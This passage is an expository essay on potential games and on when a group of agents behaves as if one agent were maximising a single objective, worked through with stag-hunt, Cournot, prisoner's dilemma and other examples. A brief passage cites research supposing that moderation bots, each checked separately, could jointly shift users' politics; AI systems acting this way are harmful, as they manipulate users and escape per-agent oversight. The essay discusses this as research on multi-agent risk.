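# When one agent's goal can be read as an equilibrium among its parts

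## One agent or many: the two descriptions

Many systems consist of parts that seem to make choices of their own. A company has departments, a market has buyers and sellers, and some theories of the mind divide a person into drives with different goals. Such a system can be described in two ways. In the first, the whole is a single agent that does whatever best serves its goal. In the second, each part is an agent, and the system settles where no part can do better by changing its own behaviour. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, asked whether the two descriptions can coincide for an industry of a few large firms, so that firms pursuing their own profits behave as if one agent were maximising a "fictitious" objective. The same question arises for committees, brains and neural networks.

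Two hunters make a system small enough to describe completely. Every morning, each decides, without consulting the other, whether to hunt a stag or trap hares. It takes two people to bring down a stag. If both hunt the stag, each gets 3. A hunter who goes after it alone gets −1 for the wasted morning. A hunter who traps hares gets 0, whatever the other does.

In the two-agent description, each hunter wants the best morning for himself, so he goes after the stag if he expects company and traps hares if he doesn't. In the one-agent description, the pair is a hunting party whose score is 3 when both go after the stag, 1 when both trap hares, and 0 when they split up. If one hunter changes his plan while the other keeps his, the party's score rises or falls by exactly as much as that hunter gains or loses. The score is therefore enough to predict every change of plan that either hunter would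 make on his own. The numbers, but not the story, come from *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2023).

| First hunter | Second hunter | Payoffs (first, second) | Party's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| stag | stag | 3, 3 | 3 |
| stag | hares | −1, 0 | 0 |
| hares | stag | 0, −1 | 0 |
| hares | hares | 0, 0 | 1 |

### Players, payoffs and potentials

In game theory, the hunters are *players*, and the number each receives is a *payoff*. A *profile* lists one choice for each player. In the profile (stag, hares), the first hunter goes after the stag and the second traps hares. A *best response* is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff while the others' choices stay fixed. If one hunter traps hares, the other's best response is to trap hares too, since a payoff of 0 is higher than −1. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which every player's choice is a best response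 to the others. The hunt has two Nash equilibria, (stag, stag) and (hares, hares), leaving aside randomised choices.

A lone decision-maker has a *utility function* in place of a payoff. It assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent wants more. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a driver who values a seaside road at 7 in sunshine, 5 under cloud and 1 in rain, and the highway at 5 in any weather. If sunshine, cloud and rain are equally likely, the seaside road averages about 4.3, so a driver who maximises expected utility takes the highway.

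The party's score is a *potential function*, and a game that has one is a *potential game*. Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973, and Monderer and Shapley developed the theory in 1996. Write uᵢ for the payoff of player i and P for the potential. Then for any two choices a and b of that player, and any fixed choices of the others,

uᵢ(b, others) − uᵢ(a, others) = P(b, others) − P(a, others).

In Milchtaich's equivalent formulation, each player's payoff is P plus a second term that depends only on what the other players do. For either hunter, that term is 0 if his partner goes after the stag and −1 if his partner traps hares. He can't control it, so it doesn't affect his choice. If both hunters received P instead of their own payoffs, neither would have a reason to act differently. More generally, as *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) explains, a potential game is strategically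 equivalent to one in which every player receives P, and a game with such a common payoff resembles a single optimisation problem.

The term that drops out of the hunters' decisions still affects how well they fare. If they hunt a boar instead of a stag, they get 1 each by hunting together, a hunter who goes alone is injured and gets −3, and trapping hares still gives 0. In this game, the second of two that Milchtaich compares, the potential has the same values as before, except that the 3 now belongs to both trapping hares and the 1 to both hunting the boar. The party's score is therefore highest when each hunter gets 0, although both would get 1 from the boar. Because a potential measures what each player gains by changing alone, it can rank one outcome above another that every player prefers.

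### Three claims about the single objective

Someone who says that a group "maximises" a function may mean that every optimum of the function is an equilibrium, that every equilibrium is an optimum, or that the parts increase the function's value as they adjust to one another. People often treat these claims as the same, but even in a potential game, one can be true while another is false.

*Distributed control and game design* (2019) gives a short proof that every optimum is an equilibrium. When P is at its maximum, no player can gain by changing alone, because P would have to rise by the same amount. P always has a maximum when there are finitely many profiles, so every finite potential game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The argument also covers local maxima that are not global, because it needs only that no single player's change raises P. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli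 and Plumb (2025) note in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* that the equilibria without randomisation are exactly the local maxima of P.

But an equilibrium need not be an optimum. Two hunters who both trap hares are in equilibrium with a score of 1, when a score of 3 is available. Identical payoffs don't cure this. In Milchtaich's simplest example both players receive the score itself, so that their interests coincide completely, and the profile worth 1 is still an equilibrium. An agent who controlled both hunters would send them both after the stag. Two hunters who control one choice each cannot make that move, and whoever tries it first loses by it. (The claim does hold under extra conditions. If choices are quantities on a continuous scale and P is smooth and concave, shaped like a single hill, then every equilibrium sits at the top.)

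Milchtaich reports that Kohlberg and Mertens, writing in 1986 about the stability of equilibria, did not address the difference between the two peaks because they thought it a matter for bargaining before play begins. Milchtaich himself proposes adding up the incentives along a path. In the common-payoff game, the first player to leave the lower equilibrium loses 1 and the second, following him, gains 3, so the overall incentive to move is +2. This gives the higher peak, the maximum of P, a special status among the equilibria, though it doesn't give either player a reason to move first.

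If the hunters revise their plans one at a time, each changing only when he gains, then every change raises P. There are finitely many profiles, so the process must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. To this extent the hunters do behave like a single agent trying to increase P, although they may end at the lower peak.

It also depends on the hunters taking turns. If they start at (stag, hares) and both revise at once, each responding to what his partner did the day before, the first switches to hares and the second to the stag. The next morning they switch back. They go on like this for ever, and P stays at 0, its lowest value. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that this usually happens in two-player games whose potential takes independent random values, provided each player has enough choices. Simultaneous best responses then enter a two-step cycle within log ε / log(3/4)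 steps, with probability at least 1 − ε. Setting ε to 0.05 gives a cycle within ten steps at least 95% of the time. Like the hunters, the players alternate around two equilibria without reaching either. With three or more players, the same rule reached an equilibrium in their simulations with a probability that approached 1 as the number of choices grew. So whether a pair will look like one agent climbing towards a goal depends on the timing of their moves as well as their payoffs.

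### When the claim is empty

A simpler way to get a single objective is to let F be 1 at every equilibrium of a game and 0 at every other profile. The optima of F are then exactly the equilibria, which P does not guarantee. This works for any game that has an equilibrium, even one between players with directly opposed interests. But F is useless, because nobody can write it down without first finding the equilibria, and after that it adds nothing. The claim that some function is maximised at the equilibria is therefore empty when it is made about a single fixed game.

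The difference between F and P appears when circumstances change. Suppose a landowner pays 2 to each hunter who traps hares. Adding the bonuses to P gives 3 when both go after the stag, 2 when they split up and 5 when both trap hares. Both going after the stag is still a local peak, which is correct because a hunter who deserts his partner now gets 2 instead of 3. Adding the bonuses to F gives 1, 2 and 5, which wrongly implies that each hunter would desert. P gets the new case right because it contains the size of each loss (3 for deserting a joint stag hunt, before the bonus), while F only shows that there is a loss.

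Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) address a similar problem of empty descriptions in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a part of a system as an agent, relative to some utility function, if it responds to every circumstance in a way that maximises that function. But a constant utility function rates all outcomes equally, so any behaviour is optimal and even a stone counts as an agent. They observe that the predictions of such a description are vacuous rather than false. They therefore reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for something whose policy differs between at least two settings of its surroundings.

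Even a thermostat meets that standard, so a serious claim needs more. The single objective must either track what each part would gain by deviating, as a potential does, or stay the same and keep predicting the system's behaviour as circumstances change. Economists have tests for whether a game has a potential. Inferring a goal from behaviour alone is harder, because many goals fit the same behaviour.

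### Minds made of parts

Game theorists usually start with separate players and ask what they do together, whereas Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, started with a single mind and divided it into parts. *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (Minsky, 1977) draws on a theory he was developing with Seymour Papert, in which the mind is an organised society of very simple "agents" that communicate with each other. Minsky extended the idea in *The Society of Mind*, and in its *Prologue* he promises to build a mind from "many little parts, each mindless by itself".

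The book's best-known example is Builder, the part of a playing child's mind that makes towers of blocks. Minsky writes in *The World of Blocks* that Builder seems to know how to build towers when watched from outside, but that inside it there are only switches that turn one another on and off. He calls Builder an "agency" in the first view and an "agent", which knows nothing, in the second. He also insists that no part be intelligent, because a theory with an intelligent part would resemble the famous chess-playing machine that concealed a man.

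Later writers have credited the parts with more agency. Sotala, summarising the idea for AI alignment researchers, describes subagents as independently acting components of a mind, each of which may have its own beliefs and goals. He allows that they may instead be more passive, such as sets of beliefs that one system consults in turn. Comparing the two descriptions requires only that a subagent have choices and a payoff of its own, so whether it is an agent in any richer sense can stay open.

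In *Hierarchical Agency*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory in which wholes and parts are the same kind of object, so that one definition covers a company and its employees, or a person and that person's drives. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. He also wants the theory to represent goals and to describe conflict between levels, such as when a whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. Garrabrant and colleagues already apply one standard of rationality to a group and its members, but Kulveit finds their framework better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals.

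An ordinary game also fails his test, because the players are maximisers but together they produce an equilibrium, which is a different kind of thing. A potential game comes closer, since the players maximise their payoffs and the party, with the reservations above, maximises P. But the party still has nothing one could call a belief.

Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory rule for when a collection of agents forms a larger one. In practice he follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asks whether attributing beliefs and desires to the collection helps to predict it. A reviewer of his essay suggested a sharper test, in which a choice is intentional if some belief and some utility function make it the *only* best choice. This rules out constant utility. By this test, each player in a game can have a goal while the pair has none. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or the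 flip of a fair coin, and both flip. Either player's flip can be intentional if that player expects the opponent to anticipate any definite choice. The pair's joint choice cannot be intentional if nothing outside the pair is uncertain, because two coin flips only average the four definite results, and an average never beats the best of them.

The same reviewer saw a practical reason to care. People may be collections of subagents, which would complicate aligning an AI system with what a person wants. Showing that such a collection counts as a single agent might remove the complication. Groups of AI systems raise a worry in the other direction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) compares them to termites. No single termite has the goal of building a mound, but that goal may predict the colony's behavior very well. In the paper's example, the moderation bots on a social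 network each try to raise engagement or filter unwanted posts, and together they shift users' politics. Checking each bot separately would reveal no political aim. Hammond and colleagues call such cases speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of none among advanced AI agents.

Treating two agents as one can mislead just as badly. If two hunters trap hares every morning but each would rather share a stag, an observer who treats them as a single agent could wrongly conclude that they prefer hares.

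## Competing firms that jointly maximise something none of them wants

In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot described two owners of mineral springs who sell to the same customers. Each decides how much water to bottle, and the price falls until all of it sells. Suppose that bottling costs nothing and that the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂ when the owners bottle q₁ and q₂. The first owner's profit is then

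u₁ = q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂),

and the second owner's profit is u₂ = q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂).

The first owner's profit changes at the rate 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ as he bottles more. He does best where this rate is zero, at q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. The second owner's best response has the same form, and both conditions hold only when each bottles 4. The price is then 4, and each owner earns 16.

A single owner of both springs would bottle 6 in all, sell it at 6 and earn 36. The two rivals earn only 32 between them. They could agree to bottle 3 each and share the 36, but if the second owner keeps to that agreement, the first can raise his profit from 18 to 20.25 by bottling 4.5. This is the same temptation as in the prisoner's dilemma. Together, the two owners do maximise something, but it is neither their joint profit nor the profit of either owner, who would earn 36 if the other closed.

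### Adding up the gains

A potential has to change by the mover's gain at every step, which gives a recipe for finding one. Start with both springs idle. Let the first owner go from 0 to q₁, then let the second go from 0 to q₂, and add their gains. The first gains q₁(12 − q₁), because he has the market to himself. The second gains q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂). The total is

P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

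Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy (2024), in *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games*, prove that when the players switch one at a time from one profile to another, every potential changes by the sum of each player's gain from their own switch. Two potentials of the same game can therefore differ only by a constant.

The recipe produces a function for any game, so we still have to check that this one is a potential. Here P − u₁ = 12q₂ − q₂², which does not depend on q₁, so when the first owner changes his output, P and his profit change by the same amount. P is symmetric in q₁ and q₂, so the same is true for the second owner.

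To find the peak, write a for q₁ − 4 and b for q₂ − 4. Then

P = 48 − ½[a² + b² + (a + b)²].

The bracket is zero when both owners bottle 4 and positive everywhere else, so P reaches its maximum of 48 at the equilibrium. When both owners keep their agreement to bottle 3 each, P is 45. If the first owner breaks it by bottling 4.5, his profit rises by 2.25 and P rises to 47.25. The second owner's best response is to bottle 3.75, which raises his profit by about 0.56 and P to about 47.81. Over these two steps, their joint profit falls from 36 to about 30.9.

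### What the function measures

P equals the joint profit plus q₁q₂. When the first owner bottles one more unit, the price falls by 1 and the second owner loses 1 on each of his q₂ units. A single owner of both springs would take that loss into account, but a rival ignores it. Adding q₁q₂ cancels the loss, so when either owner changes his output, P changes by as much as his own profit does.

It also differs from the benefit to society. Total surplus, which adds the customers' gains to the owners' profits, is 12Q − Q²/2 for a total output of Q. Joint profit, P and total surplus each have their maximum in a different row of this table:

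| Output of each spring | Profit of each owner | Joint profit | P | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 36 | 45 | 54 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 72 |

Slade asked what an industry maximises when it lies between a monopoly, which maximises profit, and a competitive industry, which behaves as if an agent were maximising social welfare. For Cournot's springs, the answer is P, which equals the total surplus minus half the sum of the squared outputs. With one spring, P is the owner's profit. As the number of springs grows, each one's output shrinks and so does the amount subtracted, which at equilibrium is 16 for two springs, 5.5 for eleven and about 0.7 for ninety-nine. Many small owners together therefore come close to maximising social welfare, although none of them cares about it.

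As in the stag hunt, P would also serve as a common payoff. If a government paid each owner a bonus equal to the profit that the other's output would have earned without competition, both would receive P and would still bottle 4 each. The two games are equivalent only when each owner acts on his own. If the owners could sign a binding agreement, the original owners would agree on 3 each, but owners who received P would stay at 4.

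Within that limit, P's peak still matches the firms' output when conditions change. A tax of 3 on every unit subtracts 3(q₁ + q₂) from P and moves its peak to 3 units each. The taxed owners also settle at 3 units each, the output they could not sustain by agreement.

### From traffic to oligopoly

Rosenthal introduced *congestion games* in 1973. Each player chooses facilities, such as roads, and the delay or expense of using a facility depends only on how many players use it. Suppose three drivers can each take a bridge or a motorway. The motorway always takes 25 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes with one car, 20 with two and 30 with three. In equilibrium, two drivers take the bridge and one takes the motorway, because any driver who switched would take 5 minutes longer.

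Rosenthal's potential is built from driving times, which drivers want to be short, so the equilibrium is at its minimum. It is the sum, over all roads, of the time a single car would need, the time each car would need if there were two, and so on up to the actual number of cars. With two drivers on the bridge, the potential is 10 + 20 + 25 = 55, compared with 60 for one or three drivers and 75 for none. It differs from total driving time, which is lower with one driver on the bridge (60 minutes) than with two (65). As with the springs, the potential adds up what the players would experience if they arrived one by one and newcomers did no harm to those already there.

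Economists reached the idea through the study of oligopoly. Slade (1989), in *The Fictitious Payoff Function*, showed that the market acts as if it were maximising one function in a certain class of dynamic games. The function turns the hard problem of finding equilibrium plans for several firms at every stage into an ordinary optimisation problem. Her 1994 paper gave necessary and sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to be "observationally equivalent" to a single optimisation. Monderer and Shapley (1996) added the definition now in use and practical tests for whether a game has a potential. Nocke and Schutz (2025), in *Oligopoly, Complementarities, and Transformed Potentials*, credit Slade together with Monderer and Shapley as the pioneers of this literature.

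### Testing for a potential

Suppose both owners start with an output of 3. The first raises his output to 5, then the second does, then the first returns to 3, and then the second does too. The first owner gains 2 on each of his moves, and the second loses 2 on each of his, so the gains sum to zero. This must happen if a potential P exists, because P returns to its starting value at the end of the loop. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse for finite games. If the movers' gains sum to zero around every four-step loop in which two players each change once and change back, while everyone else stays put, the game has a potential. Longer loops need no separate check, because they can be broken down into four-step loops.

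Owners who can bottle any amount have infinitely many loops to check, so for them the test uses derivatives. For a very small loop, the sum of the gains depends on how much each owner's output affects the other's marginal profit. It vanishes everywhere when

∂²u₁/∂q₁∂q₂ = ∂²u₂/∂q₁∂q₂

at every profile. In Cournot's market both sides are −1. With more players, the equality has to hold for every pair. Arefizadeh and colleagues extend the test to players who choose several numbers at once, such as a price and an advertising budget. Each of one player's numbers then has to pass the test with each of the other's.

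A production cost that depends only on an owner's own output drops out of the cross-derivative, so the game still has a potential when the springs have very different costs. A curved relation between output and price usually rules one out. If the price is p(Q), the two cross-derivatives are p′ + q₁p″ and p′ + q₂p″, which differ whenever p″ isn't zero and the owners bottle different amounts.

### When every equilibrium is a peak

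Unlike the stag hunt, which had an equilibrium at the lower of two peaks, Cournot's market has equilibria only where P is highest, because of P's shape. If the choices form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible profiles is also possible, and P is smooth and concave, then every equilibrium is a global maximum. At an equilibrium no player can raise P alone, so P doesn't rise in any direction that changes a single choice. Because P is smooth, it can't rise in a combined direction either, and a concave function that rises in no direction is at its maximum.

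If each spring can bottle any amount from 0 to 6, the set of possible outputs is convex. The second derivatives of P are −2 for each owner and −1 across them, and since (−2)(−2) − (−1)² = 3 is positive, P is strictly concave. The equilibrium at 4 each is therefore the only one. *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) contains a stronger result for this kind of game. Even if an adviser draws a profile at random and privately recommends each player's part in it, the only advice that everyone has reason to follow is to play the profile that maximises P. So a trade association could not get the owners to bottle 3 each by advice alone.

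This property is easy to lose. If the owners can bottle only whole crates, 5 crates for the first and 3 for the second is also an equilibrium. The first earns 20 with either 4 or 5, and the second earns 12 with either 3 or 4. P is 47 there, one below the peak, and both owners would have to change their output to reach the peak.

A kink in the shared payoff can also create an equilibrium that falls short of the maximum. Suppose that one worker makes left shoes, another makes right shoes, each can make up to ten, and both receive the number of complete pairs. This payoff is concave, but making three each is an equilibrium because neither worker gains by making a fourth shoe alone. In *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026) study games that combine a collective benefit with individual rewards, which players may perceive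 with a bias such as a stronger reaction to losses than to gains. They show that the equilibria still coincide with the maxima of the potential if the collective benefit is differentiable. The individual rewards can have kinks without affecting this result, because each depends on only one player's choice. When the collective benefit itself has kinks, they add a small term that makes the potential strictly concave, which selects a single equilibrium close to an equilibrium of the original game.

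P may also be smooth without being concave. Suppose each spring's waste spoils the other's water, so that the first owner's price is 12 − q₁ − 3q₂ and the second's is 12 − q₂ − 3q₁. Bottling 2.4 each is an equilibrium, with P at 28.8. But P is 36 when one spring bottles 6 and the other closes, which is also an equilibrium. The equilibrium at 2.4 each is unstable. If the second owner bottles 2.5 by mistake, the first owner cuts back to 2.25, the second expands to about 2.63, and they continue until the first spring shuts. This illustrates Slade's result that equilibria that are not maxima of the function are unstable except in special cases.

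### Unequal effects

So far each owner has affected the other equally. Suppose now that the second spring's water tastes different and its price is 10 − q₂ − ½q₁, while the first owner's price is still 12 − q₁ − q₂. The cross-derivatives are −1 for the first owner and −½ for the second, so there is no exact potential. But if one counts the second owner's profit double, the effects are equal again, and the function

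12q₁ − q₁² + 20q₂ − 2q₂² − q₁q₂

changes by exactly the first owner's gain and by twice the second's. It has its peak at 4 each, which is the equilibrium of this market too. Such a function is a *weighted potential*. Each player's gain is the change in the function multiplied by a positive number that may vary from player to player but not from profile to profile. Two players always have one if their cross-effects are constant and have the same sign.

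The weights may reflect only a choice of units. In a survey commissioned in Stockholm in 2001, drivers valued a minute at 0.98 kronor on the way to work or school and at 3.30 kronor on business trips. When two drivers, one of each kind, delay each other equally, their effects on each other are equal in minutes but unequal in kronor. Farokhi, Krichene and colleagues (2013) cite the survey in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Potential Functions* and point out that this matters because the choice of units does not change the equilibrium, provided that delay depends only on the total traffic.

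With an *ordinal potential*, even the sizes of the gains no longer matter. The function only has to rise whenever the player who moves gains, and only then. As long as both springs are in use, Cournot's original market has a simple one:

W = q₁q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂).

This is the first owner's profit multiplied by q₂, which he can't change, and also the second owner's profit multiplied by q₁. The method works for any price curve if both springs have the same unit cost and we subtract that cost from the price. Nocke and Schutz note that such a game has an exact potential if we replace profits with their logarithms.

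W and P have the same peak, but they rank other profiles differently. P is 45 both when each owner bottles 3 and when each bottles 5, while W is 54 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the first owner goes from 3 to 5, that owner's profit rises from 18 to 20. If the second then does the same, the second's profit falls from 12 to 10. These changes cancel in money but not in percentages, since the rise is about 11% and the fall about 17%. The owners' behaviour can't show which comparison is right, because no single owner ever has to choose between the two profiles. An observer can work out from such a market which changes each owner would make, but the overall ranking of profiles depends partly on how the observer chooses to measure gains.

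Nocke and Schutz looked for increasing transformations of profit that would give price-setting firms with several products an exact potential, whatever their unit costs and whichever firm owned which product. They found that only linear and logarithmic transformations qualified. They also observed that Monderer and Shapley's derivative test can determine whether a smooth game has an exact potential, but that no comparable test exists for ordinal potentials.

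### When no potential survives

Ewerhart (2017), in *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games*, found conditions that every ordinal potential game must meet. The simplest concerns the signs of the cross-effects. Suppose the first firm sells a designer bag at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂, and the second sells an imitation at 4 − q₂ + q₁. Imitations lower the original's price by making it less exclusive, but people will pay more for a copy when they see more originals. In equilibrium, each firm again produces 4. The table below gives the mover's gain at each step of the earlier loop for the original springs, the springs with different water, and the bags.

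| Move | Same water | Different water | Bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm, 3 to 5 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Second firm, 3 to 5 | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| First firm, 5 to 3 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Second firm, 5 to 3 | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| Sum | 0 | +2 | +8 |

Doubling the second firm's entries in the middle column brings the sum to zero. In the last column, the firm that moves gains at every step. No function can rise with each of those gains, because it would have to end the loop higher than it started, at the same profile. Ewerhart proves that such a loop exists whenever two players' cross-effects have opposite signs at an equilibrium where both could move in either direction. A small enough square around the equilibrium forms such a loop, because each player's payoff is close to a parabola there. His examples include a dominant firm competing with several small ones, and a market in which one firm sets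 a price and the other a quantity.

Suppose that two lobbyists compete for a contract, and each wins with a probability equal to his share of their total spending. The game has an ordinal potential if the contract is worth the same to both, but not if it is worth even slightly more to one of them. At the equilibrium in the unequal case, the lobbyist who values the contract more would respond to a small increase in his rival's spending by spending more, while the other would respond to such an increase by spending less.

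With three or more players, effects of the same sign no longer guarantee a potential. Suppose three firms in a circle sell similar goods, and when any firm raises its price, twice as many customers move to the firm on its left as to the firm on its right. Multiplying the effects around the circle gives 8 in one direction and 1 in the other. Ewerhart shows that these products must be equal at an equilibrium if any ordinal potential exists. Weighting the firms' profits can't make the two products equal, for the same reason that no set of currency values is consistent with exchange rates that yield a profit on a round trip.

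The market for bags still settles down. If both firms start at 3 and take turns making their best responses, the first goes to 4.5, the second to 4.25, the first to about 3.88 and the second to about 3.94, with both approaching 4. An observer who saw only the final outputs could not tell this market from the two springs. Taxing one firm at a time would reveal the difference. A tax of 1 per unit on either spring raises the other's output from 4 to about 4.33. The same tax on imitations raises the output of originals from 4 to 4.2, but a tax on originals lowers the output of imitations from 4 to 3.8.

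## Small games whose joint choice serves no shared goal

Kulveit objected that an equilibrium of an ordinary game is not an agent. Cleo Nardo's *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* avoids this objection by weakening the definition of an agent so that an equilibrium also meets it.

### Optimisers that combine into optimisers

Nardo describes an agent by the options it would accept in each situation it might face. A *task* is a function that assigns a payoff to every option, where a payoff can be a number, a list of numbers or a description of what happens. An *optimiser* is a rule that takes any task and returns a set of acceptable options. For options X and payoffs R, it has the form

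ψ: (X → R) → P(X),

where P(X) is the collection of all sets of options. A utility maximiser is the optimiser that returns the options with the highest payoff. Another optimiser returns every option whose payoff is within some fixed slack of the highest.

When two optimisers play a game, each faces the task of choosing with the other's choice held fixed. A pair of choices, called a profile, is an equilibrium if each player's choice is acceptable in the task that player faces. The *Nash sum* of the two optimisers is the rule that takes any game and returns its equilibria. Since a game assigns a payoff to every profile, it is also a task, with profiles as its options. The Nash sum returns a set of those options, so it is an optimiser too and can be combined with a third player in the same way.

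Most of this mathematics is older. Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva used such rules, which they called selection functions, to study games in which players take turns. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (2014) traces the idea to proof theory. *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (Hedges, 2013) extended the theory to games with simultaneous moves. When every player is a maximiser, the equilibria are the usual Nash equilibria without randomisation (*Compositional game theory*, 2016).

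One reader of Nardo's essay thought the result trivial. The reply conceded that the mathematics is trivial, but noted that the result fails if agents are defined more narrowly, for example by their utility functions. However, almost anything meets the wider definition. A rule that returns "heads" in every task is an optimiser, much as a stone is an agent with a constant utility function. It is more informative to ask which properties of the members carry over to the group.

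### Matching pennies

Two players each put down a coin. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match, and the second wins 1 from the first if they differ. Whichever sides are showing, the loser would gain 2 by turning over their own coin, so there is no equilibrium without randomisation. A utility maximiser with finitely many options always accepts at least one, but the Nash sum of these two maximisers is the empty set, so Nardo allows an optimiser to accept no options.

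If the loser turns over his coin each time, the players cycle through all four profiles, and whoever moves gains 2. The gains are the same in the market for bags when each firm can produce only 3 or 5. Because every step in the cycle is a gain, not even an ordinal potential exists. The market for bags had an equilibrium at 4, between the two outputs, and the coin game also has one in between, where each player flips his coin. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, and Hedges generalised the theorem to players who aim at something other than maximising a number. But flipping both coins fails the test for an intentional joint choice, because no utility function makes it the pair's only best option.

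### The prisoner's dilemma

Two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate by staying silent or defect by informing on the other. The third column of the table gives their payoffs, and the fourth gives a potential. The last column is for a second game, which swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and his partner.

| First prisoner | Second prisoner | Payoffs | P | Payoffs in the second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
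| cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | 2 | 5, 0 |
| defects | cooperates | 5, 0 | 2 | 0, 5 |
| defects | defects | 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 1 |

In the original game, a prisoner gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so both defect. An option is *Pareto-efficient* if no available alternative is better for at least one party and worse for none. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, because both prisoners would prefer mutual cooperation. When a prisoner switches to defecting, P rises by exactly that prisoner's gain, so its only peak is at mutual defection. P ranks the profiles in the opposite order to the prisoners' total payoff, which is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both do.

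Nardo uses this game to show that the Nash sum of two utility maximisers is not a utility maximiser. Nardo means that no single utility function over pairs of payoffs picks out the equilibria of every game the two might play. This is compatible with the pair ending up where P is highest in this particular game.

Nardo argues that both prisoners prefer 3, 3 to the 1, 1 they get. This rules out every group utility that rises with the members' payoffs, but not a perverse one that rates 1, 1 highest. The second game rules that out too. Each prisoner does better in it by cooperating, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium gives 3, 3. Both games have the same four pairs of payoffs, so a group utility would have to rate 1, 1 highest to predict the first game and 3, 3 highest to predict the second. The second game does have a potential (0 when both cooperate, −3 when one defects and −7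 when both do), but it is a different function, and one has to work it out again from the new arrangement of payoffs.

Both predictions assume that a prisoner can change his own choice while the other's stays fixed. Nardo also sketches a speculative variant for prisoners who are exact replicas and reason that they will choose alike. In the original game, each then compares only the two outcomes in which their choices match, 3 and 1, and both cooperate.

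### Two cousins

Nardo's third example uses only one game. Angelica is looking after her cousin Tommy, and their grandmother has given each of them a cookie. If only Angelica is awake, she takes both cookies. If only Tommy is awake, he causes mayhem and gets them into trouble. If both are awake or both asleep, each keeps one cookie. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| Angelica | Tommy | Payoffs (Angelica, Tommy) | P |
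|---|---|---|---|
| asleep | asleep | 1, 1 | 0 |
| awake | asleep | 2, 0 | 1 |
| asleep | awake | −2, 0 | −1 |
| awake | awake | 1, 1 | 2 |

Both being awake is an equilibrium, because Angelica would drop to −2 if she fell asleep and Tommy would drop to 0 if he did. But both being asleep is not an equilibrium, because Angelica could wake up and take the second cookie. Since the two profiles have the same outcome, no function of outcomes can have its maximum at one and not the other, so no utility function over outcomes describes Angelica and Tommy as a pair.

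Nardo calls an optimiser *consequentialist* if it never accepts one option while rejecting another with the same payoff. Each cousin is consequentialist, but the pair isn't. Nardo wonders whether groups can follow rules about acts in this way when their members care only about results.

Single players can have this property too. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) describes a contest with two contestants and three judges. Two of the judges only want to have voted for the winner. If one of these two faces a pair of votes for the first contestant, she wins however he votes, but he is satisfied only if he votes for her too. He can be given a payoff function only if the outcome includes the votes as well as the winner.

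The same approach works for the cousins. P depends on who is awake, so it can assign two profiles different values even if the same people get the cookies. Nardo notes that any decision rule becomes consequentialist once the decision counts as one of its own consequences.

But a potential that ranks arrangements of the parts is an odd sort of goal, because it is based on what each part would gain or lose by changing alone. P is 2 higher when both cousins are awake than when both are asleep, though each has one cookie either way. If a neighbour offered to wake both at once for a fee, a single agent with P as its goal would pay up to 2, while neither cousin would pay anything. P correctly predicts every change that one cousin would make alone, but treating it as the pair's goal gives a wrong prediction about this joint change.

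### Splitting a game into three parts

Matching pennies is pure conflict and the prisoner's dilemma has a potential, but most games are a mixture. *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, by Candogan, Menache, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, represents each profile as a point, connects two points if a single player can move between them, and labels the connection with that player's gain. It proves that every finite game splits in exactly one way into a potential, a harmonic and a nonstrategic part. In the potential part, each gain is the difference between the potential's values at two profiles, so gains sum to zero around any loop. In the harmonic part, the gains and losses from all the changes available at a profile sum to zero. Matching pennies is harmonic because in every profile the loser would gain 2 by switching and the winner would lose 2. The nonstrategic part of a player's payoff depends only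 on what the others do.

With two players and two options each, the harmonic part is the average gain around the loop of four profiles. For the springs with different water, the gains between outputs of 3 and 5 were +2, −1, +2 and −1, an average of ½. Subtracting ½ from each leaves gains that sum to zero. But that market also had a weighted potential, and the harmonic part vanishes if the second owner's profit is counted double. A game with a harmonic part therefore has no exact potential but can still have a single objective, and the size of the harmonic part depends on the units used to compare the players' payoffs.

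The prisoner's dilemma has no harmonic part, and its payoffs split as follows.

| Profile | Payoffs | Potential part | Nonstrategic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 4, 4 |
| only the first defects | 5, 0 | 1, −½ | 4, ½ |
| only the second defects | 0, 5 | −½, 1 | ½, 4 |
| both defect | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

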